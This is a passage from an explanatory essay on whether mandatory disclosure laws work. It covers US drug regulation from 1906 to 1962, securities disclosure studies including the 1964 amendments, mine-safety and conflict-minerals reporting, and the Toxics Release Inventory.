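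It also gave officials no power to stop the sale of a dangerous drug if its label was accurate. In the 1930s some two dozen brands of slimming pill contained dinitrophenol, which speeds up the metabolism and can cause cataracts. Most clinicians who knew how to evaluate such drugs had stopped using it, but its makers advertised it heavily in newspapers and on the radio. The FDA could only publicise such cases, which it did with an exhibit of products then legally on sale. A journalist named the exhibit the "Chamber of Horrors". Members of Congress and visitors to the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago saw it, but Congress did not pass a new law until 1938.

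### A private tester with power over doctors' drugs

The AMA had set up its own tester, the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, in 1905, before Congress acted. The Council had no legal powers, and manufacturers submitted their drugs voluntarily. They did so because the AMA's journal refused advertisements for drugs the Council had not accepted, and companies that sold through doctors needed to reach them. The Council would not accept a drug with a secret formula. It published a yearly list of the products it had accepted, and reports on some it had turned down.

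The Council could go further than the Bureau in two respects. It could reject a drug because the evidence did not support the maker's medical claims, which the Bureau could not do after *Johnson* without proving fraud. It could also publish a bad result without waiting for a court. The Council had influence because it could withhold something firms wanted, much like the stamp on the shrimp.

But this influence did not extend beyond the medical profession. Patent medicine makers sold directly to the public and advertised in newspapers, which depended on their money. Some of their contracts let them withdraw their advertising if a state restricted their trade, so here the threat to withhold advertising helped the sellers. The AMA was also not a disinterested judge of these products, since, as Law and Libecap point out, they competed with its members. People bought patent medicines instead of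 seeing a doctor.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze. Nobody there had tested the mixture for safety or checked the medical literature on the solvent, and either step would have revealed the danger. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

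Selling an untested poison as a medicine was legal. In 1906 Congress had listed eleven substances that labels had to mention, and diethylene glycol was not one of them. A wider duty to disclose would not have helped, because the company had no safety data.

The FDA had a case only because Massengill had called its product an elixir rather than a solution. An elixir by definition contains alcohol, and this product had none, so the label was false. FDA staff searched warehouses, pharmacies, doctors' offices and patients' medicine cabinets for the remaining bottles, and the government charged the company with selling a misbranded drug, the only offence it had committed.

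### What the veto added and what it cost

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938 required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Labelling cases no longer required proof of fraud. Manufacturers now had to wait while officials examined the evidence, whereas under the old act people had gone on taking a suspect drug while officials built a case against it.

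The best-known success of the power to refuse a drug involved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly asked the company applying to sell it in the United States for more evidence, and the drug never went on general sale there. Congress reacted to the scandal in 1962 by strengthening the veto. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained more control over clinical trials.

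In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 rules did more harm than good. The number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half, and he estimated that patients lost far more from missing or late medicines than they gained from protection against useless ones. In the main reply, which Law describes in a survey of American food and drug regulation, Peter Temin found that much of the decline came before 1962, so the rules could not have caused all of it. But Steven Wiggins later concluded that FDA approval had reduced the supply of new medicines, and comparisons between countries found that new drugs generally reached European patients sooner than American ones.

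Some loss therefore seems well established, but its size depends on how many drugs would otherwise have reached the market and how many of those would have worked. The dispute is also about the proof of effectiveness that Congress began requiring in 1962, so it has little bearing on whether the safety review of 1938 was worth having.

The harm done by a weak drug law is easier to count than the harm done by slow approval. Doctors could name the people the elixir killed, but when someone dies because a useful drug arrives two years late, the death certificate doesn't record the delay. Researchers have to estimate these deaths with models, and they disagree about the assumptions.

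### Did the weak law prepare the strong one or delay it?

The elixir is a standard example in a familiar account of regulation, in which public outrage at a disaster forces politicians to act. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, write that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow tragedies or scandals. According to the rival theory, capture, industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

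The elixir deaths broke a deadlock in Congress. Bills to replace the 1906 act had been before it since 1933, but the patent medicine industry and its allies had held them up. The deaths also changed what Congress passed. Law reports that no earlier bill had required approval before sale. FDA officials had learned what was wrong with the old law from three decades of lost cases, and they had asked for a stronger version of it rather than for approval before sale. According to the FDA's history of the 1938 act, their requests included food standards, a ban on false therapeutic claims, clearer rights to inspect factories and control over advertising.

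Still, the old law had created the agency that was ready to use the opportunity. Its inspectors knew how to trace a product, and its lawyers could show Congress where the law had failed. Carpenter's encyclopedia entry *Pure Food and Drug Act* calls the 1906 act the most consequential regulatory statute in American history, largely because it empowered the bureau that grew into the FDA. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of his later history of the agency, describes officials who worked to expand their influence through such opportunities. A disaster of the same size in a country without an inspectorate might have produced a weaker law, or one that nobody could enforce.

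Congress was not willing to pass anything stronger in 1906, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's warning that disclosure crowds out better regulation does not apply to that year's law. About a hundred food and drug bills had failed in the previous 25 years. Law and Libecap analysed two Senate votes on such bills and found that in 1903 senators from states with a large patent medicine industry were significantly less likely to support one. By the vote of February 1906, after the *Collier's* articles, that link had faded. A bill that included a veto would have given the same industry more reason to fight. The crowding-out argument is more convincing for the years after 1912, because the Sherley Amendment let Congress appear to have dealt with fake cures, and Congress did not remove the need to prove fraud for another 26 years.

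A veto also does not require a weaker law to come first. In 1902, four years before the labelling act, Congress required makers of vaccines and serums to hold a federal licence, after a contaminated antitoxin had killed thirteen children in St. Louis. Disasters do not reliably produce such laws. The FDA used the deaths of diabetics who trusted Banbar as an exhibit, but Congress passed a new law only after a single product killed more than a hundred people within a few weeks.

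## Did securities disclosure change how companies behave?

Congress decided against a government veto over shares and bonds five years before it gave the FDA one over new drugs. The Securities Act of 1933 lets a company sell the public a poor investment as long as it discloses the required facts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC to enforce this rule and required companies listed on stock exchanges to keep reporting after the sale. Economists have argued about the effects since the 1960s. They now have fairly good evidence that investors gained, but less evidence that managers ran their companies differently.

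### What the SEC may refuse

Under the *Securities Act of 1933*, a company that wants to sell securities to the public must first file a registration statement, which anyone may read. It describes the company's business, debts, accounts, insider shareholdings and plans for the money. The statement takes effect on the twentieth day unless officials find it incomplete or inaccurate in an important way. They can then delay it until the company corrects it, but must let the corrected statement take effect. A company could therefore sell shares in a project to dig for gold in an empty field if it disclosed that its geologists had found no gold.

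Sellers of patent medicines had claimed official approval under the 1906 drug law, and Congress tried to stop sellers of securities from doing the same. A section of the U.S. Code, *Unlawful representations* (2019), forbids telling a buyer that registration means the SEC has "passed upon the merits" of a security. The SEC still has to warn investors about companies that claim its approval.

SEC staff look at every reporting company's filings at least once every three years. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), they can ask a company for more information or a revised document, and they later publish the correspondence. They do not consider whether the company is a suitable investment for anyone or guarantee that its disclosure is accurate.

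Many state regulators could do more than enforce disclosure. Kansas passed a securities law in 1911 that other states copied. *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations* (Hilke, 1984) notes that most state laws went well beyond disclosure and dealt with the merit of an offering. A state official who thought the terms unfair to buyers could refuse the offering even if the company had hidden nothing. This protects people who would never read a registration statement, but officials can misjudge an investment. In 1980, Massachusetts regulators thought Apple's first share offering too risky and kept it from individual investors in the state.

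### Auditors, signatures and lawsuits

The 1933 act relies on company officials, outside experts and buyers, as well as the SEC, to catch lies. A company's chief executive, its senior financial officers and most of its directors must sign the registration statement, and any accountant or engineer who certified part of it must consent in writing. If the statement is false, buyers can sue. Prosecutors in the Banbar case had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, but buyers suing under the 1933 act do not. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, while its directors, its accountants and the banks that sold the issue can escape liability by proving that they took reasonable care to check the statement.

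*Mandated Disclosure and Stock Returns* (Ferrell, 2003) describes a similar provision in the 1934 act. Anyone who makes a misleading statement in a required report is liable to investors who relied on it and traded at a price it affected. Investors in companies outside these laws had much weaker rights. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2005) reports that state courts generally refused to let them sue an accountant for careless work unless they had dealt with the accountant directly. They could sue for fraud, but it was very hard to prove. Audited accounts from such a company were therefore less believable than the same accounts from a company listed on an exchange.

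Liability complicates the evidence as residual powers do, because managers who behave better after a disclosure law may fear lawsuits more than what investors will read.

### Early studies that found little benefit

In 1964 the economist George Stigler tested whether buyers of new shares did better after the law than before it. According to Seligman (2024), a legal scholar who defends mandatory disclosure, Stigler took large new industrial issues from 1923 to 1928 and from 1949 to 1955 and tracked each one's price for five years. He measured performance relative to the market, so a share that rose by 20% while the market rose by 50% counted as a 20% loss (1.20 ÷ 1.50 = 0.80). If the law had stopped companies from overcharging for new shares, the later group should have done better. Stigler concluded that the law had made no important difference.

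He also found that the later shares varied much less around the market average. He suggested that the SEC had kept risky companies out, although three years earlier he had written that the spread of prices in a market is a measure of ignorance, and by that measure the change could count as a success for disclosure. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that companies may have sold fewer risky shares because investors could now see the risk and refused to buy them. They also corrected errors in Stigler's data and found that the later shares had done better in each of the five years after issue. Stigler redid the calculation and found that they had done better in four of the five, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

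Correcting the data could not fix the study's design, which compared two groups of shares issued more than twenty years apart, with the Depression and a world war in between. Stigler had no group of new shares that the law did not cover, so he could not tell what would have happened to the later shares without it.

Hilke found another flaw, which both Stigler and his critics had missed. Companies in the 1920s already had to disclose a great deal. Most states required it, railways filed long public reports with a federal commission, and the New York Stock Exchange began requiring outside audits in 1928. Hilke struggled to find anything in the early federal rules that earlier rules had not covered. Stigler had therefore compared one disclosure regime with another. His result could mean that disclosure does little, or that state and exchange rules had already achieved most of what it can do.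 But the old regime may have worked less well in practice than on paper, since officials complained before 1933 that they could not catch people who broke the state laws.

George Benston's 1973 study of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 compared 314 companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had published their sales figures before the act with 193 that had not. The act should have changed more for the 193, so if investors valued disclosure, those companies' shares should have moved differently from the others. Benston found almost no difference between the groups before or after the act.

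Ferrell gives two reasons why this comparison is weak. Many of the 193 companies had already published their profits and balance sheets, so the act changed less for them than Benston supposed. The act also made companies in both groups liable for misleading reports. If liability was its most important effect, Benston was comparing two groups that had received the same treatment, and he would have found no difference however well the act worked.

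The Depression affected both studies. Share prices varied less after the 1930s. Defenders of the law attributed this to disclosure, while Benston attributed it to the Depression. Carol Simon later estimated that variability across the whole market fell by 45% during the Depression. She also found that investors priced new issues more accurately after 1933, but in her data too, it is hard to separate the law's effect from the economy's.

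### The 1964 amendments

Thirty years later, Congress created a much better test. Until 1964, a company's duties depended largely on where its shares traded. Companies on an exchange had to register with the SEC, file regular accounts, tell shareholders about directors and their pay before a vote, and report what shares insiders held and traded. Other companies traded "over the counter", which means through dealers. Those that had sold a large issue of shares to the public since 1936 had only the first two duties, and the other over-the-counter companies had none.

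The SEC examined a sample of over-the-counter companies in the early 1960s and found that a quarter sent shareholders no financial information. It also reported that 93% of its fraud cases between January 1961 and July 1962 involved companies outside the 1934 act's disclosure rules. In August 1964 Congress extended all four duties to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders, and the shareholder threshold for reporting later fell to 500.

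Companies on the exchanges had been under the same rules since 1934, so researchers could use them as a comparison group, and the Depression did not complicate the comparison. Greenstone and colleagues collected the prices of 1,196 over-the-counter shares from old issues of the financial weekly *Barron's*. They sorted the companies by size and by what they disclosed before anyone had seriously discussed the law. The returns below are what shareholders earned above the interest on safe government bills. They cover January 1963 to November 1965, when Congress debated and passed the law and most companies first complied.

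| Companies | Number at the start | Disclosure duties before and after | Return above government bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large over-the-counter, not reporting | 240 | None, then four | 55.9% |
| Large over-the-counter, already reporting | 738 | Two, then four | 43.8% |
| Small over-the-counter, not reporting | 124 | None, unless they grew | 38.0% |
| Small over-the-counter, already reporting | 94 | Two, unless they grew | 31.7% |
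| Listed on an exchange | 1,915 | Four throughout | About 48% for those matched to the first group |

The newly covered companies did best, as they should have if investors valued disclosure. But they beat listed companies of similar size and valuation by only 7.8 percentage points, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Greenstone and colleagues therefore adjusted for four patterns that finance researchers use to explain share returns. In simplified form, their equation for each week is

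*R*(newly covered) − *R*(listed) = α + β₁(market) + β₂(size) + β₃(value) + β₄(momentum) + error

The first pattern is the return on the whole market. The other three are the tendencies of small companies, cheaply valued companies and companies whose shares have recently done well to earn different returns from the rest. The weekly abnormal return, α, is the return left after accounting for these four patterns. Estimates of α range from 0.078% to 0.149% a week, or 11.5% to 22.1% over 148 weeks. For the companies in the sample, that was worth between $3.2 billion and $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars.

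These figures depend on the adjustment being accurate. Greenstone and colleagues tested it on the following 58 weeks, when almost no news about the law emerged, and found no significant abnormal return for any group. The newly covered companies also outperformed the large companies that already reported, with or without the adjustment.

The study's other test looked at individual companies. The SEC announced each company's first compliance on a different date, depending mainly on when its financial year ended, so no single event in the wider market could explain a common pattern. In the ten weeks around the announcement, the newly covered companies' shares earned about 3.5% more than expected. Abnormal returns were flat before and after those weeks. This is the study's most convincing result because it hardly changes when the adjustments are removed. But companies that already filed accounts,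 and had to add only the information about directors and insiders, also gained about 3.5%. If investors mainly wanted audited accounts, those companies should have gained less.

Ferrell studied the same law with monthly prices and concentrated on volatility, on the theory that shares move less violently when investors learn about problems early. The average variance of monthly abnormal returns fell from 140 to 90 among over-the-counter companies, while among listed companies it rose from 33 to 91. The difference-in-differences is

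(90 − 140) − (91 − 33) = −50 − 58 = −108

More than half of this effect comes from the listed companies, whose rules had not changed. Ferrell used one sample of companies up to January 1965 and another from that date, and the listed sample grew from 1,084 companies to 1,982. The added companies may have been more volatile. The drop among over-the-counter companies is harder to dismiss, since that sample stayed about the same size and the drop came in 1965, the first year of compliance. The worst monthly results also became less extreme.

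Ferrell's evidence on returns is weaker. From 1962 to 1965, over-the-counter shares did no better than listed ones overall, although they improved in 1963, when the law became likely. Greenstone and colleagues point out that Ferrell did not separate companies that already reported from those that did not. They estimate that about three quarters of the companies in his lists were already reporting, so any gain among the rest would be hard to see in the average.

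### Investors' gains and managers' conduct

A company's share price can rise without the company being better run. Suppose a company spends $300,000 a year on a private plane that its president values at $200,000. If a disclosure law reveals this to shareholders and the president gives up the plane, shareholders gain $300,000 and the president loses $200,000, a net gain of $100,000. If the company had instead been paying the president an extra $300,000 in cash, ending the payment would have raised the share price just as much, but the president would have lost as much as shareholders gained. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain they measured came from transfers like this.

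Greenstone and colleagues looked for changes in the companies' results. Between 1962 and 1966, listed companies' yearly profits rose by an average of 8.6% of their 1962 market value. The newly covered companies' profits rose by 3.0 to 3.8 percentage points more. Their sales also grew much faster on average, but a few companies account for most of that gap. At the median, the gap was between 9 and 17 percentage points. This fits the idea that managers who expected scrutiny paid more attention to profit. But most of these companies first filed in 1965, so much of the growth may have come before the disclosures. Greenstone and colleagues also do not report whether the same companies were already growing faster before 1962.

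The price gains also raise the question of why these companies had not already chosen to disclose, if doing so made them worth at least a tenth more. According to the theory of unravelling, good firms disclose without a law because silence makes buyers suspicious. Many of these companies were large enough for an exchange and could have disclosed by joining one. Greenstone and colleagues suggest that insiders often held enough shares to block a move, and that no single shareholder would pay for a campaign that benefited all of them. A manager who owns few shares also has less reason to disclose than Grossman's apple seller, who keeps the higher price that an honest label brings. The manager gets little of the gain and may lose perks such as a company plane.

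The 1964 estimates may not apply to companies in general. Most of the newly covered companies had given up chances to raise money or join an exchange to avoid disclosure, so they may have had more to hide than other companies.

### Companies that left

A company can also avoid a disclosure rule by leaving the market the rule covers. In 1999 regulators required companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for small companies' shares, to file reports with the SEC. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that the cost of reporting forced many smaller companies off the service. Shares in the companies that stayed and began to report became easier to trade. So did shares in companies that had already been reporting, perhaps because investors trusted the whole market more once the companies that didn't report had gone.

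The companies in that study had an average market value of about $9 million, compared with about $280 million for those Congress newly covered in 1964. Much of the cost of reporting does not depend on a company's size. If accountants and lawyers charge $100,000 a year, that is more than 1% of the value of a $9 million company but less than 0.04% of the value of a $280 million one. Greenstone and colleagues note that companies whose managers chose to leave rather than report lost 6% to 25% of their market value, a loss borne by shareholders.

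In 2021, the SEC stopped brokers from publicly quoting prices for companies that did not publish current information. Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays*, followed more than 3,000 securities without current disclosures. Roughly 800 of the companies began to disclose before the deadline, and the rest lost their public quotes. Dealers offered both a buying and a selling price for about 90% of the securities that lost public quotes before the deadline, and for less than 15% of them afterwards.

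Shares in companies that agreed to disclose rose by 19.5% relative to the market within three days. Shares rose even in companies that reported no revenue or growing losses, so investors cannot have been responding only to good news in the accounts. They were probably also paying more for shares they could still trade easily. At about three quarters of the companies, insiders chose not to disclose, so the rule failed to inform investors in those companies. Outside shareholders there were left with shares that were harder to sell and no more information than before.

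The fear of driving companies away now influences American policy. The number of companies listed on US exchanges fell from about 8,000 in 1996 to about 4,200 in 2022, for reasons that may have little to do with disclosure. In May 2026 the SEC proposed two changes to the rules for reporting companies. In a speech published by Columbia Law School, its chairman, Paul Atkins, called them the foundation of his agenda to "Make IPOs Great Again." An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.

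### Mine safety

So far the beneficiaries have been investors, whom the law set out to protect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 used the same regular financial reports to try to protect miners. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) required companies that operate mines to include their safety violations, penalties and mining deaths in these reports. They also had to file a separate notice soon after certain serious events, such as a federal inspector's order about an imminent danger.

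The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, already published safety records on its website, so the new rule revealed almost nothing. It put the same facts in securities filings, where investors were used to looking, which let researchers measure the effect of attention separately from the effect of new information.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, they found that the disclosure rule reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, and that productivity fell by 0.9% relative to mines not covered by the rule.

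Investors reacted to the repeated information. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC as well, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website, and the share price typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing reacted most strongly. Christensen and colleagues conclude that greater awareness probably explains the improvement in safety.

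Mines report their own injuries, so a company worried about investors might have recorded fewer of them without making anyone safer. Two other findings count against this. Citations, which government inspectors write, fell by a similar proportion. Productivity also fell, which suggests that mines spent time on precautions, because leaving injuries out of the records would not slow work.

Public alarm is a more serious rival explanation. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 men at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which belonged to a listed company. The comparison accounts for the pressure this put on all American mines, but not for any extra pressure on well-known listed companies. Inspectors could also still impose penalties and order miners out of dangerous areas, so the 13% is an estimate of what publicity added to existing enforcement.

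### Conflict minerals

Another part of Dodd-Frank aimed to cut off money to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold had to find out whether the metal came from Congo or its neighbours and say in their financial reports what they learned. Congress hoped that customers and investors would then push manufacturers to stop buying from mines that funded the fighting.

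The first reports, in 2014, gave them little to act on. Sankara, Patten and Lindberg (2019), in *Mandated social disclosure*, studied how the stock market responded to what they call the "poor quality" of this reporting. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, found that most of the companies could not determine where their minerals came from.

A company that runs a mine knows which violations inspectors found there and can correct them. A phone manufacturer may be several suppliers away from the smelter, where ore from different mines may already have been mixed. The law could make the manufacturer ask its suppliers where their minerals came from, but many of them did not know either. Investors who read the resulting reports could not tell which manufacturers had financed a militia, and a manufacturer that could not trace its tantalum did not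 know which supplier to drop.

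## Did publishing toxic emissions make factories pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories have had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures for each plant. The inventory depends on factories being able to find out what they emit. The reported total fell by almost half in eleven years, which made the inventory a widely admired disclosure programme in environmental law. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall was real and how much of it resulted from publicity.

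### What a plant has to report

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which mainly helped American towns prepare for chemical accidents. Graham and Miller (2001) recount in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* that Congress added the Toxics Release Inventory at the last minute. Neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest, because publishing emissions figures seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

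The duty to report originally applied to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. A plant had to report on a listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. These thresholds depend on how much of a chemical the plant handles, not on how much it releases. The first list had just over 300 chemicals, which the drafters took from lists that New Jersey and Maryland had made for their own purposes. By 1995 it had more than 600. Metal mines and power plants began reporting in 1998, but the inventory has never covered cars.

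Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and they may choose how to estimate. Congress allowed this to keep the cost of reporting down, and it succeeded. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* cites an EPA estimate that each report costs $1,100 and takes just under 20 hours of work. The EPA can use the 1986 act to fine a plant for failing to report properly, but not to punish it for releasing too much. In 2024 the agency reached a $120,000 settlement with an Illinois company, DeKalb Forge, over alleged violations of the act.

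The published figures are in pounds, so a pound of a potent carcinogen counts the same as a pound of a much less toxic chemical. They also come out more than a year after the emissions, so residents can't use them to protect themselves from pollution on a given day.

In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry put 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry called the figure paranoid. The plants' own first reports came to 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times as much. Nobody had tracked these releases nationally before, so the inventory produced new information, but researchers cannot check whether releases were already falling before it began.

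### How much of the fall was real?

Graham and Miller report that releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, and that air releases fell by 61%. Most of the overall decline came in the first five years, when releases fell by 37%. They fell by another 10% in the next five years and by 4% in the last year. The decline later continued, and *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* (2024) finds that air pollution again accounted for most of it between 2007 and 2019.

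Some of the early fall in reported emissions came from changes in how plants classified their activities, not from reduced pollution. A plant might describe an activity as recycling one year and as part of the production process the next, which meant it no longer had to report it. According to a study that Graham and Miller cite, changes like this explained half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994. Reporting changes can also raise the figures. In 1994 the paper industry adopted new estimating methods that increased reported methanol emissions at some mills tenfold.

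The thresholds can also make reductions look larger than they are. Suppose a plant uses 10,200 pounds of a cleaning solvent and releases 4,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,900, but it stops reporting because its use has dropped below the threshold. The public total falls by 4,000 pounds, although actual releases fell by only 100. This can happen without the manager intending it, but managers of plants just above the threshold have a reason to get below it.

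Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, estimated that up to 40% of Massachusetts's reported decline in toxic emissions may have come from plants that fell below the reporting thresholds and no longer had to report. Even at that upper estimate, the thresholds leave most of the decline unexplained. When Bennear sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the thresholds could also put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

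Researchers still have to decide how to count plants that are missing from the inventory. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026), a study of data from 1992 to 2023, treats a plant that disappears for a year as having released nothing, on the ground that the omitted releases are probably small. It warns that a zero does not prove that the plant emitted nothing.

Air monitors can check the plants' reports without relying on the plants' honesty. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's monitors and found that large reported drops in emissions did not always match drops in the air. A mismatch does not prove that a particular plant misreported, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses. Still, a 46% fall in reported releases cannot be taken as an equal fall in what people breathed.

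*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* goes further and attributes the apparent reductions largely to changes on paper. It also points out that plants shifted waste elsewhere without generating less of it. Total toxic waste from manufacturing, most of which plants recycle or treat, grew by 5% between 1991 and 1999, but manufacturing output grew by 48%, so waste per unit of output fell by about 29% (1.05 ÷ 1.48 = 0.71). Moving waste can also be an improvement, since people living beside a plant are better off if its solvents go to a recycler than if they evaporate.

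Whether factories polluted less depends on where their waste went. When a large metal recycler raised its prices in the mid-1990s, plants sent their waste to landfills instead. EPA officials calculated that disposal of metals on land rose by 185 million pounds between 1995 and 1998, while shipments to recyclers fell by 169 million.

The best evidence of a real clean-up comes from oil refineries. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) linked the inventory to confidential census records of what each refinery bought and made. Refineries can't easily replace listed chemicals with unlisted ones, because crude oil makes up more than 90% of their inputs. Between 1987 and 1992 the average refinery used more of three important groups of toxic materials but reported releasing less of them. Output also rose and shifted towards petrol and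 jet fuel, which tend to go with higher releases.

Refineries' reported toxic air releases fell by about 40%, or about 42 million pounds, between 1988 and 1995. Their toxic water releases rose by 54%, but because these started at a low level, the increase was less than 3 million pounds.

Bui concludes that the improvement was real. The refineries reported their own releases, and census data on inputs and output cannot rule out misreporting. But cleaner refineries were also slightly less productive, as one would expect if they were spending money on pollution control and not just changing the numbers they reported.

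### Investors, neighbours and managers

The EPA first released the data in June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Together, these studies seemed to show that publishing the data lowered share prices, which led companies to pollute less.

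Bui found a flaw in the first link. An event study averages many companies to cancel out chance movements, and the usual calculation assumes that each company's movement is independent of the others. But the EPA releases everyone's figures on the same day, so any other news that day can move all the shares together. If *N* companies have unexpected returns that typically vary by σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard error of their average is

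√(σ²/*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ])

With 50 companies and a σ of 2 percentage points, the standard error is 0.28 points if ρ is zero, and an average loss of 0.7% is too large to put down to chance. If ρ is only 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.93 points, and the same loss could easily be due to chance.

The oil companies in Bui's study lost an average of 0.7% on the first release day, a statistically significant loss by the usual method. Bui then treated the companies as a single portfolio to account for their shares moving together. Returns differed significantly from those predicted from the market's movements on only four of 50 days around the annual releases, and on two of those four the shares had gone up. Chance alone would produce significant differences on two or three of the 50 days.

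This result weakens Hamilton's evidence and Konar and Cohen's, but doesn't refute either. Bui studied only petroleum companies, whose shares respond far more to oil prices than to toxic releases. On the day of the 1990 release, for instance, the oil exporters' cartel OPEC announced a price increase. Also, if the share-price falls were only noise, there must be another explanation for Konar and Cohen's finding that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* offers one, citing follow-up work which found that firms that appeared to cut emissions had mostly exploited the reporting rules.

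*How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) compared how quickly thousands of plants improved after the EPA expanded its chemical list and they had to report new substances. Plants owned by privately held firms improved faster than those owned by listed companies. This casts further doubt on the idea that investors drove the change, because if falling share prices had been the main pressure, the listed companies should have improved faster.

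Plants near their company's headquarters also improved faster. Doshi and colleagues had expected this because senior managers live in the community that reads about the plant, and a nearby head office can more easily send people who know how to fix the problem. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also compares only plants that had to report, so it shows which plants improved most, but not how much they would have improved without the requirement.

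Evidence on whether disclosure lowered nearby house prices is mixed. Bui and Christopher Mayer studied repeat sales of houses in Massachusetts and found that reported releases had no significant effect on prices in a postal district. Doshi and colleagues cite other research that found disclosure lowered the value of nearby houses. Postal districts may be too large to show an effect on the streets closest to a plant. Bui also notes that a fall in house prices might benefit a polluting plant, presumably because land for expansion gets cheaper.

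Managers may have reacted before any of these people did. Newspapers and campaigners used the annual data to publish lists of top polluters, and Graham and Miller write that executives on a list wanted above all to be off it by the following year. They therefore favoured better maintenance, new cleaning procedures and simple substitutions over redesigning processes, which would take years. This fits the steep early fall and the slower one afterwards, although the 1990s boom also made later reductions harder.

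The lists were poor guides to danger because they ranked plants by the weight of the chemicals they released. A company could get off a list by cutting large releases of a fairly harmless chemical while ignoring smaller releases of a more toxic one. Still, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16% between 1995 and 1999, more than twice as fast as releases overall.

In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that ranked local polluters for anyone who typed in a postal code. The president of the chemical manufacturers' association almost immediately warned members that they would have to make further cuts.

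### Pollution limits and state targets

American factories also faced ordinary pollution rules during these years. In 1990 Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, and ordered new controls on toxic emissions. Three pulp and paper mills account for 40% of the fall in toxic discharges to surface water after 1988. One closed, another cut production because demand was weak, and the third installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA.

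Bui used two differences between refineries to estimate how much such rules contributed. The first was local air quality. Counties that fail national standards for common pollutants such as sulphur dioxide have to impose stricter controls. These standards do not depend on toxic releases, but refineries in failing counties released 2.6 fewer pounds of toxic chemicals per barrel of daily capacity than refineries elsewhere. The average was 8.7 pounds. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution also had lower toxic air releases, apparently because the same equipment reduced both.

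The second difference was state law. By 2004, about 35 states had added to the federal inventory. Some required extra reporting or offered plants technical help and grants, while others set statewide targets for cutting toxic releases by 10% to 70%. Refineries in states with extra reporting and support but no target were no cleaner than those in states with only the federal inventory. After a state adopted a target, its refineries released 10 to 14 fewer pounds per barrel of daily capacity than comparable refineries.

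The estimate looks too large to take literally, because it exceeds the average refinery's total releases over the period. Refineries in states that set targets also started out much dirtier, releasing 53 pounds per barrel compared with 32 in states that relied on the federal inventory, so they had more room to improve. Bui adjusted for the starting level, tested whether high emissions had led states to pass the stricter laws, and found no sign that this distorted the result.

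The inventory still matters in her explanation, because state officials could set a target for toxic releases only once they knew what the releases were. Graham and Miller likewise say that the unexpectedly large first totals added momentum to the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. If so, the inventory worked partly by leading governments to make rules, and a study that subtracts the effect of those rules will understate the inventory's effect.

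### Carbon dioxide and tap water

Two other programmes later gave researchers data from before a disclosure rule and a group of plants that the rule did not cover, both of which the inventory lacked. From 2010 the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program required any site that emitted more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year to report its emissions, and published the figures on a public website. The Department of Energy had long collected similar data from power plants of all sizes, in a form that few people looked at.

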